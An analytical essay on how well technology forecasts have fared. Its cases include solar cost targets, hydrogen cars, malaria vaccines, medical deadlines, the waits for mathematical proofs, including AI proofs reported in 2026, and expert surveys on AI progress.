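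SunShot probably deserves only part of the credit. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017) attributed the result largely to rapid falls in the cost of solar hardware. Much of that hardware came from Asian factories that had expanded to supply customers around the world, many of them subsidised by other governments. Solar panels had already been getting cheaper for decades. SunShot's planners were betting that this would speed up, since cutting the cost from 28 cents to 6 in ten years required a fall of about 14 per cent a year. From 2010 to 2017, the cost fell by about 20 per cent a year.

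Homes and businesses made slower progress. TaiyangNews' *SunShot Initiative Achieves 6 ct/kWh Goal* put them at 86 and 89 per cent of the way to their targets in 2017. Those percentages measure the reduction in cents. Costs tend to fall by a proportion each year, and on that basis homes were only about 71 per cent of the way there and needed a further cut of 38 per cent. The department's national laboratory still judged both short of their targets in early 2020. Homeowners buy the same panels as power stations but also pay for a salesperson, a permit and a crew on the roof, and cheaper panels did little to reduce those costs.

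### Hydrogen cars

In 2003, President George W. Bush committed $1.2 billion to hydrogen research, aiming to make hydrogen cars practical and affordable for large numbers of Americans by 2020. These cars run on electricity from a fuel cell, which combines hydrogen with oxygen from the air. The Department of Energy divided the goal into many dated targets for components and fuel.

| Target | Due | Result |
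|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cell system at $45 per kilowatt | 2010 | $51 in 2010, $45 in 2017 |
| Fuel-cell system at $30 per kilowatt | 2015 | $53 in 2015 |
| Hydrogen making up 6% of the storage system's weight | 2010 | little over 4% in the mid-2010s |
| Hydrogen at $2 to $3 per kilogram | 2015 | California drivers paid more than $10 |
| Cars practical for large numbers of buyers | 2020 | fewer than 10,000 sold or leased in the US |

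The fuel cell came closest to its target. Its estimated cost had been $275 per kilowatt in 2002, so engineers achieved almost all of the planned reduction by 2010, though the last few dollars took another seven years. These estimates assume a factory making 500,000 systems a year, which nobody has built. Estimates that assume large-scale production can be far below actual prices, as happened with hydrogen. In 2006, an expert panel calculated that filling stations making hydrogen from natural gas could roughly meet the price target if there were many of them. Few opened, and drivers paid several times the target price.

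Storage was the hardest technical problem. Engineers could compress hydrogen into strong tanks, but these were heavy and bulky. The planners hoped researchers would find a new material that absorbed the gas, but nobody found one good enough. In 2009 the department reduced its 2010 storage target from 6 to 4.5 per cent, so a reader who saw only the later edition would think the engineers had nearly succeeded.

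Meeting the 2020 goal required cheap fuel cells, compact storage, affordable hydrogen and a network of filling stations at about the same time. Steven Chu, the energy secretary who later launched SunShot, tried to cut the vehicle programme in 2009 and joked that it needed four miracles. Hyundai and Toyota put hydrogen cars on sale before 2020, but battery cars became practical first, so most drivers who wanted a car with no exhaust fumes had no reason to wait for hydrogen.

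### A malaria vaccine

In 2006, a group of funders and health organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO), published the Malaria Vaccine Technology Roadmap. Its first goal was a licensed vaccine by 2015 that prevented more than half of severe cases and deaths for longer than a year. The second was a vaccine by 2025 that prevented more than 80 per cent of malaria cases for longer than four years.

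Nobody had licensed a vaccine against a human parasite, but the planners had a candidate called RTS,S. In a Mozambique trial published in 2004, it had reduced severe malaria by 58 per cent over six months. The 2015 goal was therefore about the same protection for at least a year.

The larger trial, which enrolled more than 15,000 children in seven African countries, was less encouraging. Among children first vaccinated at 5 to 17 months, the older of its two age groups, the vaccine prevented about 47 per cent of severe cases in the first year. Over about four years, it prevented 32 per cent of severe cases in children who received a booster dose and almost none in those who did not.

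The score for 2015 depends on which part of the goal counts.

| What counts as arrival | Year | Timing error |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable opinion from the European regulator | 2015 | 0 |
| WHO recommendation for wide use | 2021 | +6 years |
| First routine vaccination beyond the pilot programmes | 2024 | +9 years |
| Licence and the full protection in the goal | not clearly met by 2026 | at least +11 years |

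The regulator gave its opinion in the target year, but this was not a licence, and the vaccine fell short of the required protection. WHO asked for pilot programmes before recommending it, which began only in 2019. The vaccine still proved worthwhile, as deaths among young children fell by 13 per cent in the pilot areas, and by the end of 2025 more than 20 African countries were offering a malaria vaccine. The planners set a date for a licence and a level of protection, but a health ministry could not work out from either when children would receive the vaccine.

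A second vaccine, R21, did better, preventing 68 to 75 per cent of cases in the first year of its main trial. It too fell short of the 2025 goal, which required more than 80 per cent for over four years. That forecast is still undecided, because the usual rule allows an error of 5.7 years over a 19-year horizon, so a suitable vaccine licensed by 2030 would count as a hit. In 2013 the group replaced the goal with one for 2030, which lowered the required protection to 75 per cent over two years but added a second species of malaria parasite.

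### Technical maturity and delay

In all these cases, people can easily decide afterwards that the successful technology had been ready all along. NASA's technology readiness levels avoid some of that hindsight because engineers can assign them when a project starts. The scale runs from level 1, at which somebody has observed the basic principles, to level 9, at which the technology has worked on a real mission. At level 6, engineers have tested a prototype in conditions like those in which it will operate.

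Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2008), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk, and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared technology readiness levels with delays in 28 NASA programmes, measuring each delay as a share of the planned duration. On their fitted curve, the average overrun was nearly 90 per cent for programmes that started at level 4, about 50 per cent at level 5, just under 30 per cent at level 6 and about 10 per cent at level 8. The expected overrun fell by a little over two-fifths with each extra level.

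These figures can be compared directly with the success window used for forecasts, since both are shares of the planned time. A typical programme at level 6 would finish just inside a 30 per cent window, one at level 5 would miss it, and one at level 8 would finish well inside it.

The curve fits very closely, but Dubos and colleagues fitted it to the average for each level, which hides how much individual programmes varied. Each average also depends on only a few cases, because the 28 programmes are spread over several levels. A spacecraft that needs new technology is usually more ambitious in other ways, so the new technology may not have caused all of the delay.

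GAO found much the same pattern in *Best Practices*, a 1999 study of 23 technologies in military and commercial products. The Army's Comanche helicopter started with key technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its schedule slipped by 120 per cent. An anti-tank weapon with technologies at levels 2 and 3 slipped by 62 per cent. A satellite solar array, at level 6, and new electronics for a Jaguar car, at level 8, were not delayed. The levels are only a rough guide, since the anti-tank weapon slipped less than the helicopter even though its technologies were less mature. In a larger comparison in 2006, GAO reported that development costs rose by an average of 4.8 per cent in weapons programmes that began with mature technologies and by 34.9 per cent in the others.

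### A working method or a detailed plan?

The last table brings together the main cases. "Yes" in the fourth column means that when the planners made their plan, engineers already had a method they could expect to improve enough to reach the goal. The last column is a rough judgment of how far the planners broke the goal into steps or component targets.

| Goal | Horizon | Timing error | Working method? | Detail of plan |
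|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated error correction, ARDA panel | 5 years | +14 years | no | high |
| Algorithm on several logical qubits, ARDA panel | 10 years | at least +11 years | no | high |
| IBM's four single-chip processors | 1 to 3 years | 0 | yes | moderate |
| Quantum advantage with IBM's processors | 3 years | +3 years | no | low |
| IBM's 4,158-qubit linked system | 3 years | at least +1 year | no | moderate |
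| Solar power stations at 6 cents | 9 years | −3 years | yes | high |
| Home solar at 10 cents | 9 years | late | partly | high |
| Fuel cell at $45 per kilowatt | 7 years | +7 years | yes | high |
| Hydrogen storage at 6% by weight | 7 years | more than +5 years | no | high |
| Hydrogen cars for large numbers of buyers | 17 years | at least +6 years | no | high |
| Malaria vaccine, first goal | 9 years | 0 to at least +11 years | partly | moderate |
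| Malaria vaccine, second goal | 19 years | at least +1 year, undecided | no | moderate |

Whether a working method existed explains these results better than how detailed the plan was. None of the goals marked "no" has arrived on time. The highly detailed plans include one early success, solar power stations, and some of the longest delays in the table. IBM's short list of chips was far more accurate than the ARDA panel's careful comparison of technologies.

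Short horizons can't fully explain IBM's record. In 2020, the company's date for Condor and the hoped-for date for quantum advantage were both three years away, and only Condor arrived on time. The 4,158-qubit system also had a three-year horizon. But IBM controlled the budget and design of its chips, while the vaccine roadmap was written without such control over the vaccines, so some of the difference may come from control rather than from a known method.

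A working method was not enough to keep the fuel cell on schedule. Its cost came close to the target on time but took twice as long as planned to reach it. The entries marked "partly" are also open to argument. RTS,S looked like a working method in 2006, and anyone who had marked it "yes" then would have been too confident about 2015. All the entries in that column were made after the outcomes were known, which probably makes the pattern look neater than it is. The NASA study also fits the pattern, and it is less exposed to this problem because its measure describes a technology at the start of a project.

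## Research with no known route to the goal

Planners of hydrogen cars lacked a good storage material, but they knew how much hydrogen it had to hold. People who set dates for curing cancer or preventing Alzheimer's disease often couldn't say what the missing piece was. Most of their dates proved too early. But researchers solved some other problems, such as predicting protein shapes, long before specialists expected.

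### Medical deadlines

In December 1969 a campaign group backed by the philanthropist Mary Lasker published full-page newspaper advertisements urging President Nixon to conquer cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. The House of Representatives endorsed the same date the following year. The National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed in December 1971, provided money and gave the National Cancer Institute more independence but set no date for a cure. The 1976 date was a hope held by campaigners and politicians, which Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, encouraged by saying that a cure was close. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, thought an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws.

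In the mid-1980s, leaders of the US National Cancer Institute aimed to halve the country's cancer death rate by 2000, and in 2003 the institute's director aimed to eliminate suffering and death from the disease by 2015. The age-adjusted death rate kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Doctors can now cure most cases of testicular cancer and childhood leukaemia, but cancer is many diseases, and a single target date was unlikely to suit them all.

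On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Her forecast was more modest than people remember, and the date was roughly right. A French researcher began testing a vaccine on a few people in Zaire in late 1986, and US regulators approved their first trial in 1987. Scientists knew how to make a candidate vaccine but not an effective one. In 1997 President Clinton set a goal of developing an AIDS vaccine within ten years. In the most encouraging large trial, which reported in 2009, vaccination reduced infections by 31 per cent, but a follow-up in South Africa found no protection. The virus mutates quickly and almost nobody's immune system clears it, so researchers had no natural recovery to imitate.

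In May 2012, the US government's first national plan for Alzheimer's disease set a goal of preventing and effectively treating it by 2025. No drug has yet been shown to prevent the disease. Lecanemab, which US regulators fully approved in 2023, slowed patients' decline by 27 per cent over 18 months in its main trial, but they still got worse. A lack of funding explains this failure less easily than it explains fusion's, because federal research spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose from roughly $500 million a year to more than $3.5 billion.

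| Goal | Who set the date | Date | Timing error by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer conquered | campaigners, 1969 | 1976 | at least +50 years |
| US cancer death rate halved | National Cancer Institute, mid-1980s | 2000 | at least +26 years |
| Suffering and death from cancer eliminated | the institute's director, 2003 | 2015 | at least +11 years |
| AIDS vaccine ready for testing | Heckler, 1984 | 1986 | 0 or +1 year |
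| AIDS vaccine developed | Clinton, 1997 | 2007 | at least +19 years |
| Alzheimer's prevented and effectively treated | national plan, 2012 | 2025 | at least +1 year |

The Alzheimer's date could still count as a hit, because the usual window for a date set 13 years ahead runs until late 2028. The other dates are misses, except the one for testing an AIDS vaccine.

### Arrivals that surprised specialists

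A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent about 50 years trying to predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994 they have compared their methods every two years at CASP, a contest to predict structures that experimenters have not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable with experimental results. On the hardest proteins, the winning team's typical score was around 40 or lower for the decade to 2016. DeepMind, an AI company, scored nearly 60 on them in 2018 with its AlphaFold system. In 2020 a redesigned version scored 87 on the hardest proteins, and it scored 92 across all the proteins.

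Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate who studies the structure of molecules, said this had happened decades before many people in the field would have predicted. Janet Thornton, another structural biologist, had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. These comments are weaker evidence than dated forecasts, since both scientists made them after hearing the result. The contest scores are better evidence. Anyone who extended the trend up to 2016 would have expected a much longer wait.

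Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903, so the timing error was −48 years if he remembered his forecast correctly.

### How long conjectures wait

Mathematics offers cleaner data than medicine, because a conjecture usually has a known starting date and mathematicians largely agree on what would settle it. In 2010 two writers for New Scientist used the time taken to solve 18 earlier problems to estimate when somebody would settle "P versus NP", the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. The writers gave it about a 50 per cent chance of being settled by 2024. But a sample of solved problems underestimates how long problems take to solve, because it leaves out those that are still unsolved.

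Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, included open conjectures as well as settled ones. They found usable dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia's list, and mathematicians had settled 60 of these by January 2012. A model with a constant chance of a solution, about 1 per cent each year, fitted the data reasonably well. It implies an average wait of 100 years and a median of 69, with the middle 90 per cent of waits running from 5 to 300 years. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes examples that show how widely the waits vary. Mathematicians took 8 years to prove the Adams conjecture, 24 for the Weil conjectures and 78 for the Heawood conjecture.

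Hisano and Sornette had little confidence in the rate. Three other distributions fitted about as well. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2 per cent a year, roughly as fast as the world's population, so the number of mathematicians working on them presumably grew too, and the true rate may have changed. The list also seemed to lack many conjectures that had lasted only a few years or decades, and the fit excluded waits under 20 years. The average of 100 years therefore describes famous problems that were slow to be solved, rather than typical ones.

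For P versus NP, Hisano and Sornette gave a 41 per cent chance of a solution by 2024. A constant rate of 0.01 a year gives the same figure for the 53 years since 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But 41 of those years had already passed without a solution when they wrote, and for the remaining 12 the same rate gives only about 11 per cent. The problem was still open at the end of 2024, which fits either figure.

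The constant rate fit another small set of famous problems well. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven "Millennium" problems. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. A rate of 0.01 per problem per year implies one or two solutions over that period.

### The AI proofs of 2026

Two more Millennium problems were solved within three months in 2026. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified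 it a day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. If each of the six problems still open before these two solutions had a 1 per cent chance of being solved in any year, two or more would be solved in the same year about once in 700 years.

The Riemann proof alone is weak evidence about the rate. At 0.01 a year, about 19 per cent of conjectures would still be unproved after 167 years, so a proof at that age would be unremarkable. A human mathematician may also have proved the hypothesis at about the same time. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and that mathematicians were still checking it in late November.

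Results on large sets of problems are better evidence of a change, if someone also counted the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that people usually announce AI's successes and not its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a much larger set that OpenAI gave to an unreleased model. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) covers a third set, made up of open research problems that mathematicians had graded in advance.

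| Open problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Graded research problems, by AI alone or with people | 10 of 49 | 20% |
| OpenAI's set | about 234 of roughly 4,000 | 6% |
| Difficult Erdős problems, best model, $300 each | 2 of 68 | 3% |

OpenAI published these results on 6 October, along with partial solutions to other problems. A yearly rate of 1 per cent would have produced about 40 solutions from 4,000 problems. The comparison is loose, because mathematicians probably settle ordinary open problems faster than the ones on Wikipedia's list. But 90 of the 372 problems in the release were among the 500 that AI systems had ranked as most important in mathematics, so the model was not solving only obscure ones.

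The change is uneven. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that 63 of the 68 Erdős problems were still open after extra attempts. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined 32,944 mathematics papers from March to August 2026. Authors disclosed an AI contribution to the mathematics in about 12 per cent of combinatorics papers, but in under 2 per cent of quantum algebra papers. Success doesn't seem limited to easy problems, though. Among the graded research problems, people and AI solved 6 of the 22 "moderately interesting" ones and 1 of the 3 that would count as a breakthrough.

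Counts based on published papers are less reliable because some "open" problems had already been solved. Jin and colleagues found 510 records of named problems that authors described as fully resolved with AI's help. The oldest is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, conjectured in 1913, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) says that answers to Erdős's problems are scattered through old papers and can be hard to find. An earlier project reported 13 successes among 700 listed Erdős problems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating this as a success rate for proofs, since some successes came from finding existing solutions.

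### When the rate itself can jump

A constant-rate model treats each problem as independent of the others, so solutions should arrive at scattered times. But in 2026 AI developers could apply the same new tool to thousands of problems at once, while a person who learns a powerful technique can still work on only a few at a time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the results in its release took an average of about three hours of computing each on its ChatGPT Pro service.

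A simple model can allow for such jumps. Suppose there are 100 open problems, each with a 1 per cent chance of being solved per year, and a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody discovers a method that raises the rate for every problem to 0.2 a year. Mathematicians solve about one problem a year before the discovery and about 18 in the first year after it. The chance of discovering the method within ten years is about 18 per cent, so in most decades the old rate would fit well and nobody would have reason to reject it. Yet the possibility of a jump raises any one problem's chance of being solved within ten years from about 10 to 19 per cent.

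Forecasters who ignore such jumps will tend to err in the same direction on many problems, as they did in 2026. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of success from the length of past failure, would have given the Riemann hypothesis a median further wait of about 167 years. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams reports that after the Navier–Stokes result, skilled forecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

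Forecasts from 2025 allowed for a sudden advance, but mostly expected it later. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, stood at 38 per cent in November 2025. The median date for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was August 2035. That question required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so the Riemann announcement didn't settle it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute also makes human understanding part of the goal, and expects the route to it to be arduous.

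The higher rate may not last, because AI may solve the problems that suit it and leave the rest. A forecaster who extended the 2026 rate would then expect solutions too soon, the opposite of the old mistake. The rate also does not carry over directly to medicine, because doctors need years to learn whether a drug prevents dementia, while volunteers checked the Riemann proof in a day.

### Early, scattered or both?

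The medical dates were too early. Most came from campaigners who wanted money or governments that wanted to show ambition, and neither had much reason to name a distant year. Predictions about genomic medicine were also mostly too early. Specialists with less at stake have erred in both directions. The developments in RAND's 1964 study with a usable timing error came early on average, and Japanese experts expected cloned livestock much later than it arrived.

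Very large delays don't by themselves prove bias. A ten-year forecast can be at most ten years too late, because the event can't happen before the forecast, but it can be too early by 50 years or more. If the yearly chance of success is constant and a forecaster correctly gives the median wait, half the events will come sooner, but a few will take several times as long. The average error will therefore make even an unbiased forecaster look optimistic. The share of events that came late is a fairer measure, provided the collection includes events that have not happened yet.

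Famous failures are a poor sample for that count. People remember the 1976 date for curing cancer because a government programme followed and did not achieve it. Researchers identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989, and doctors have been able to cure most patients with tablets since about 2014, but few people remember what anyone predicted about it. Quickly solved problems are missing from the famous examples, much as short-lived conjectures were missing from Wikipedia's list. Surprise successes are also a biased sample, because journalists ask specialists what they had expected mainly when the result is astonishing. The evidence suggests that dates in campaign promises tend to be too early, and that specialists' dates scatter very widely with no consistent bias towards early or late.

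### Programmes that had plans

Some of these programmes did have plans. In the 1960s, officials at the National Cancer Institute organised a search for viruses that cause human leukaemia using a chart of successive steps, much like an engineering schedule. They hoped the search would lead to a vaccine, but most human leukaemias turned out not to come from viruses. After the 1971 act, the institute drew up a national plan with the help of about 250 scientists. Reviewers led by the physician Lewis Thomas objected that the plan gave the impression that nearly all the important ideas had already been found. The Alzheimer's programme also had milestones with published dates, though many were for starting research projects rather than improving patients' health.

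No dated plan led to AlphaFold. DeepMind benefited from about 170,000 published protein structures and a contest that measured progress every two years, but nobody could tell from either which method would work or when. These fields therefore seem to be hard to predict more because researchers don't know the route than because they lack a plan.

It is hard to recognise that ignorance in advance. Spiegelman and Thomas's reviewers did so for cancer. In 1984, however, an AIDS vaccine looked like an application of a method that had already worked against polio, measles and smallpox. Alzheimer's researchers also had a plausible route in 2012, which was to clear a protein called amyloid from the brain. Two antibodies designed to do this failed in large trials within months of the plan's publication, and later ones that cleared it much more thoroughly only slowed the disease. A forecaster at the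 time could reasonably have thought either problem had a known route, and would have been too confident about the date.

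## How expert forecasts of AI have turned out

AI researchers have never had an agreed plan for reaching human-level AI, so most forecasts of when it will arrive have come from asking them. They have also given probabilities for narrower achievements, such as winning a mathematics contest or folding laundry, and many of those forecasts are now old enough to score. AI has reached most of the milestones in mathematics, language and coding sooner than experts expected. Some other forecasts were too optimistic, and the forecasts of human-level AI cannot be scored yet.

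### Surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The survey went to 1,634 researchers in 2016, and 352 replied. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were also asked about 32 narrower tasks, and at least 24 people considered each one. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

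Some respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of happening, while others gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. A combined date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50 per cent.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes two later survey rounds with very similar questions. About 17 per cent of the people contacted replied in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023. The respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and only about 8 per cent said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. In each round, a separate group estimated when machines could take over every occupation.

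| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey with a forecast of 2060, although its definition also included machines that could do "almost every" task. Among people in that survey who had also answered in 2016, the combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

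### Scoring the forecasts from 2016

Levermore (2023) checked the 32 narrower tasks in February 2023. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of them, while the experts' probabilities implied about 9. Many of the task descriptions are open to interpretation, so he thought the true number could be from 7 to 15.

The experts' Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). Multiplying their predicted time for every task by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing it by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.29. Their overall sense of the pace was therefore about right for the first few years.

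They were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Levermore thinks they had some skill at this, because the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled the dates among the tasks. But a forecaster who gave every task the same 28 per cent chance (nine in 32) would have scored about 0.22, almost as well as the experts. Levermore's method rounded the experts' probabilities down, so it may slightly understate their skill.

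AI achieved four of the eight tasks that the experts had given at least even odds. It did not achieve the other four: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games within 20 minutes, and folding laundry. It also achieved six tasks they had given lower odds, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions.

Levermore could say little about tasks with distant dates. The table adds two of these, using the combined dates from the 2016 survey.

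| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | not by February 2023 | at least +4 years |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | not by February 2023 | at least +1 year |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2024 | by February 2023 | −1 year or earlier |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | by February 2023 | −1 year or earlier |
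| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | −25 years |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems for top journals | 2059 | partly by 2026 | up to −33 years |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best student had scored 90. The last task is harder to judge because it included deciding which theorems to prove. AI proved important theorems in 2026, but people had posed most of the famous problems it solved.

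The two mathematics forecasts were far too late, though a forecast of a distant date has more room to be late. Even so, the Putnam forecast fell well outside the usual window for success, which was about ten years either way. The researchers surveyed in 2023 were also too cautious about mathematics. They expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics about 20 years after it wrote a bestselling novel, but it solved one within three years of the survey.

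Some experts seem not to have known what AI could already do. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* complained that respondents in 2022 put several tasks about five years away, although ChatGPT could do some of them within months and AI had clearly done at least one already. Grace and colleagues had kept all the old tasks in the survey, even if they thought AI had achieved them.

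### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change, and the others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants tried both to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

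Four of those questions were about AI's performance on tests. Three covered the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

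| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur. This figure greatly exaggerates their error because the outcomes were not independent. The same general improvement in language models raised all the scores, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four.

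The participants were too pessimistic about software but too optimistic about technologies that required building and paying for physical equipment. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Participants also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did.

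Across all subjects, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suits such a rule, so the comparison doesn't show that extending trends would have predicted the AI results.

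### The continuing expert panel

The institute began a monthly survey in 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. For most questions, each expert gives a median and a range, and the institute reports the median of the experts' medians. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 12 minutes on the 2016 survey.

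Most of the panel's forecasts are for 2030 or later, but AI has already reached or nearly reached a few of the levels the panel was asked about.

| Question | Asked | Median expert's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or helps substantially | August to September 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 | 2026 |
| 33% on a test of hard programming problems | November to December 2025 | end of 2030 | soon after the survey |
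| Task length at 80% success | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The first forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), in which 277 experts answered questions about AI in science. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance of a solution by 2040, while a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 per cent and another quarter put it below 30 per cent. The median forecast was right that a solution was more likely than not, but AI needed only about a year. If the median expert had assumed the same chance of success each year, the chance in the first year would have been about 6 per cent.

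The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33 per cent on one set of problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The forecast was still about five years too late, but a few problems either way would have changed the error considerably.

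The independent evaluator METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete at a set success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that the best figure at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours when its survey opened on 20 April 2026. Less than three weeks later, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Before the survey closed, the best figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase expected for the year.

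The panel has raised its expectations slightly. In spring 2026 the institute again asked how important AI would be in 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Experts who had also answered nine months earlier raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasters did much better in a survey about AI progress in 2025, which the website AI Digest ran around the start of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed.

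| Measure | Before the forecasts | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
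| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact. Forecasters underestimated the scores on two others and overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held that score down, but in February 2026 OpenAI reported that many of the tests it had checked rejected correct solutions. This makes the overestimate less certain.

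These forecasts were easier than the earlier ones because they covered only a year, the forecasters knew each starting score, and many had fresh information. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent and the SWE-bench score to nearly 72 per cent. Figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* imply that about two-thirds of the people on the leaderboard made their forecasts after that announcement.

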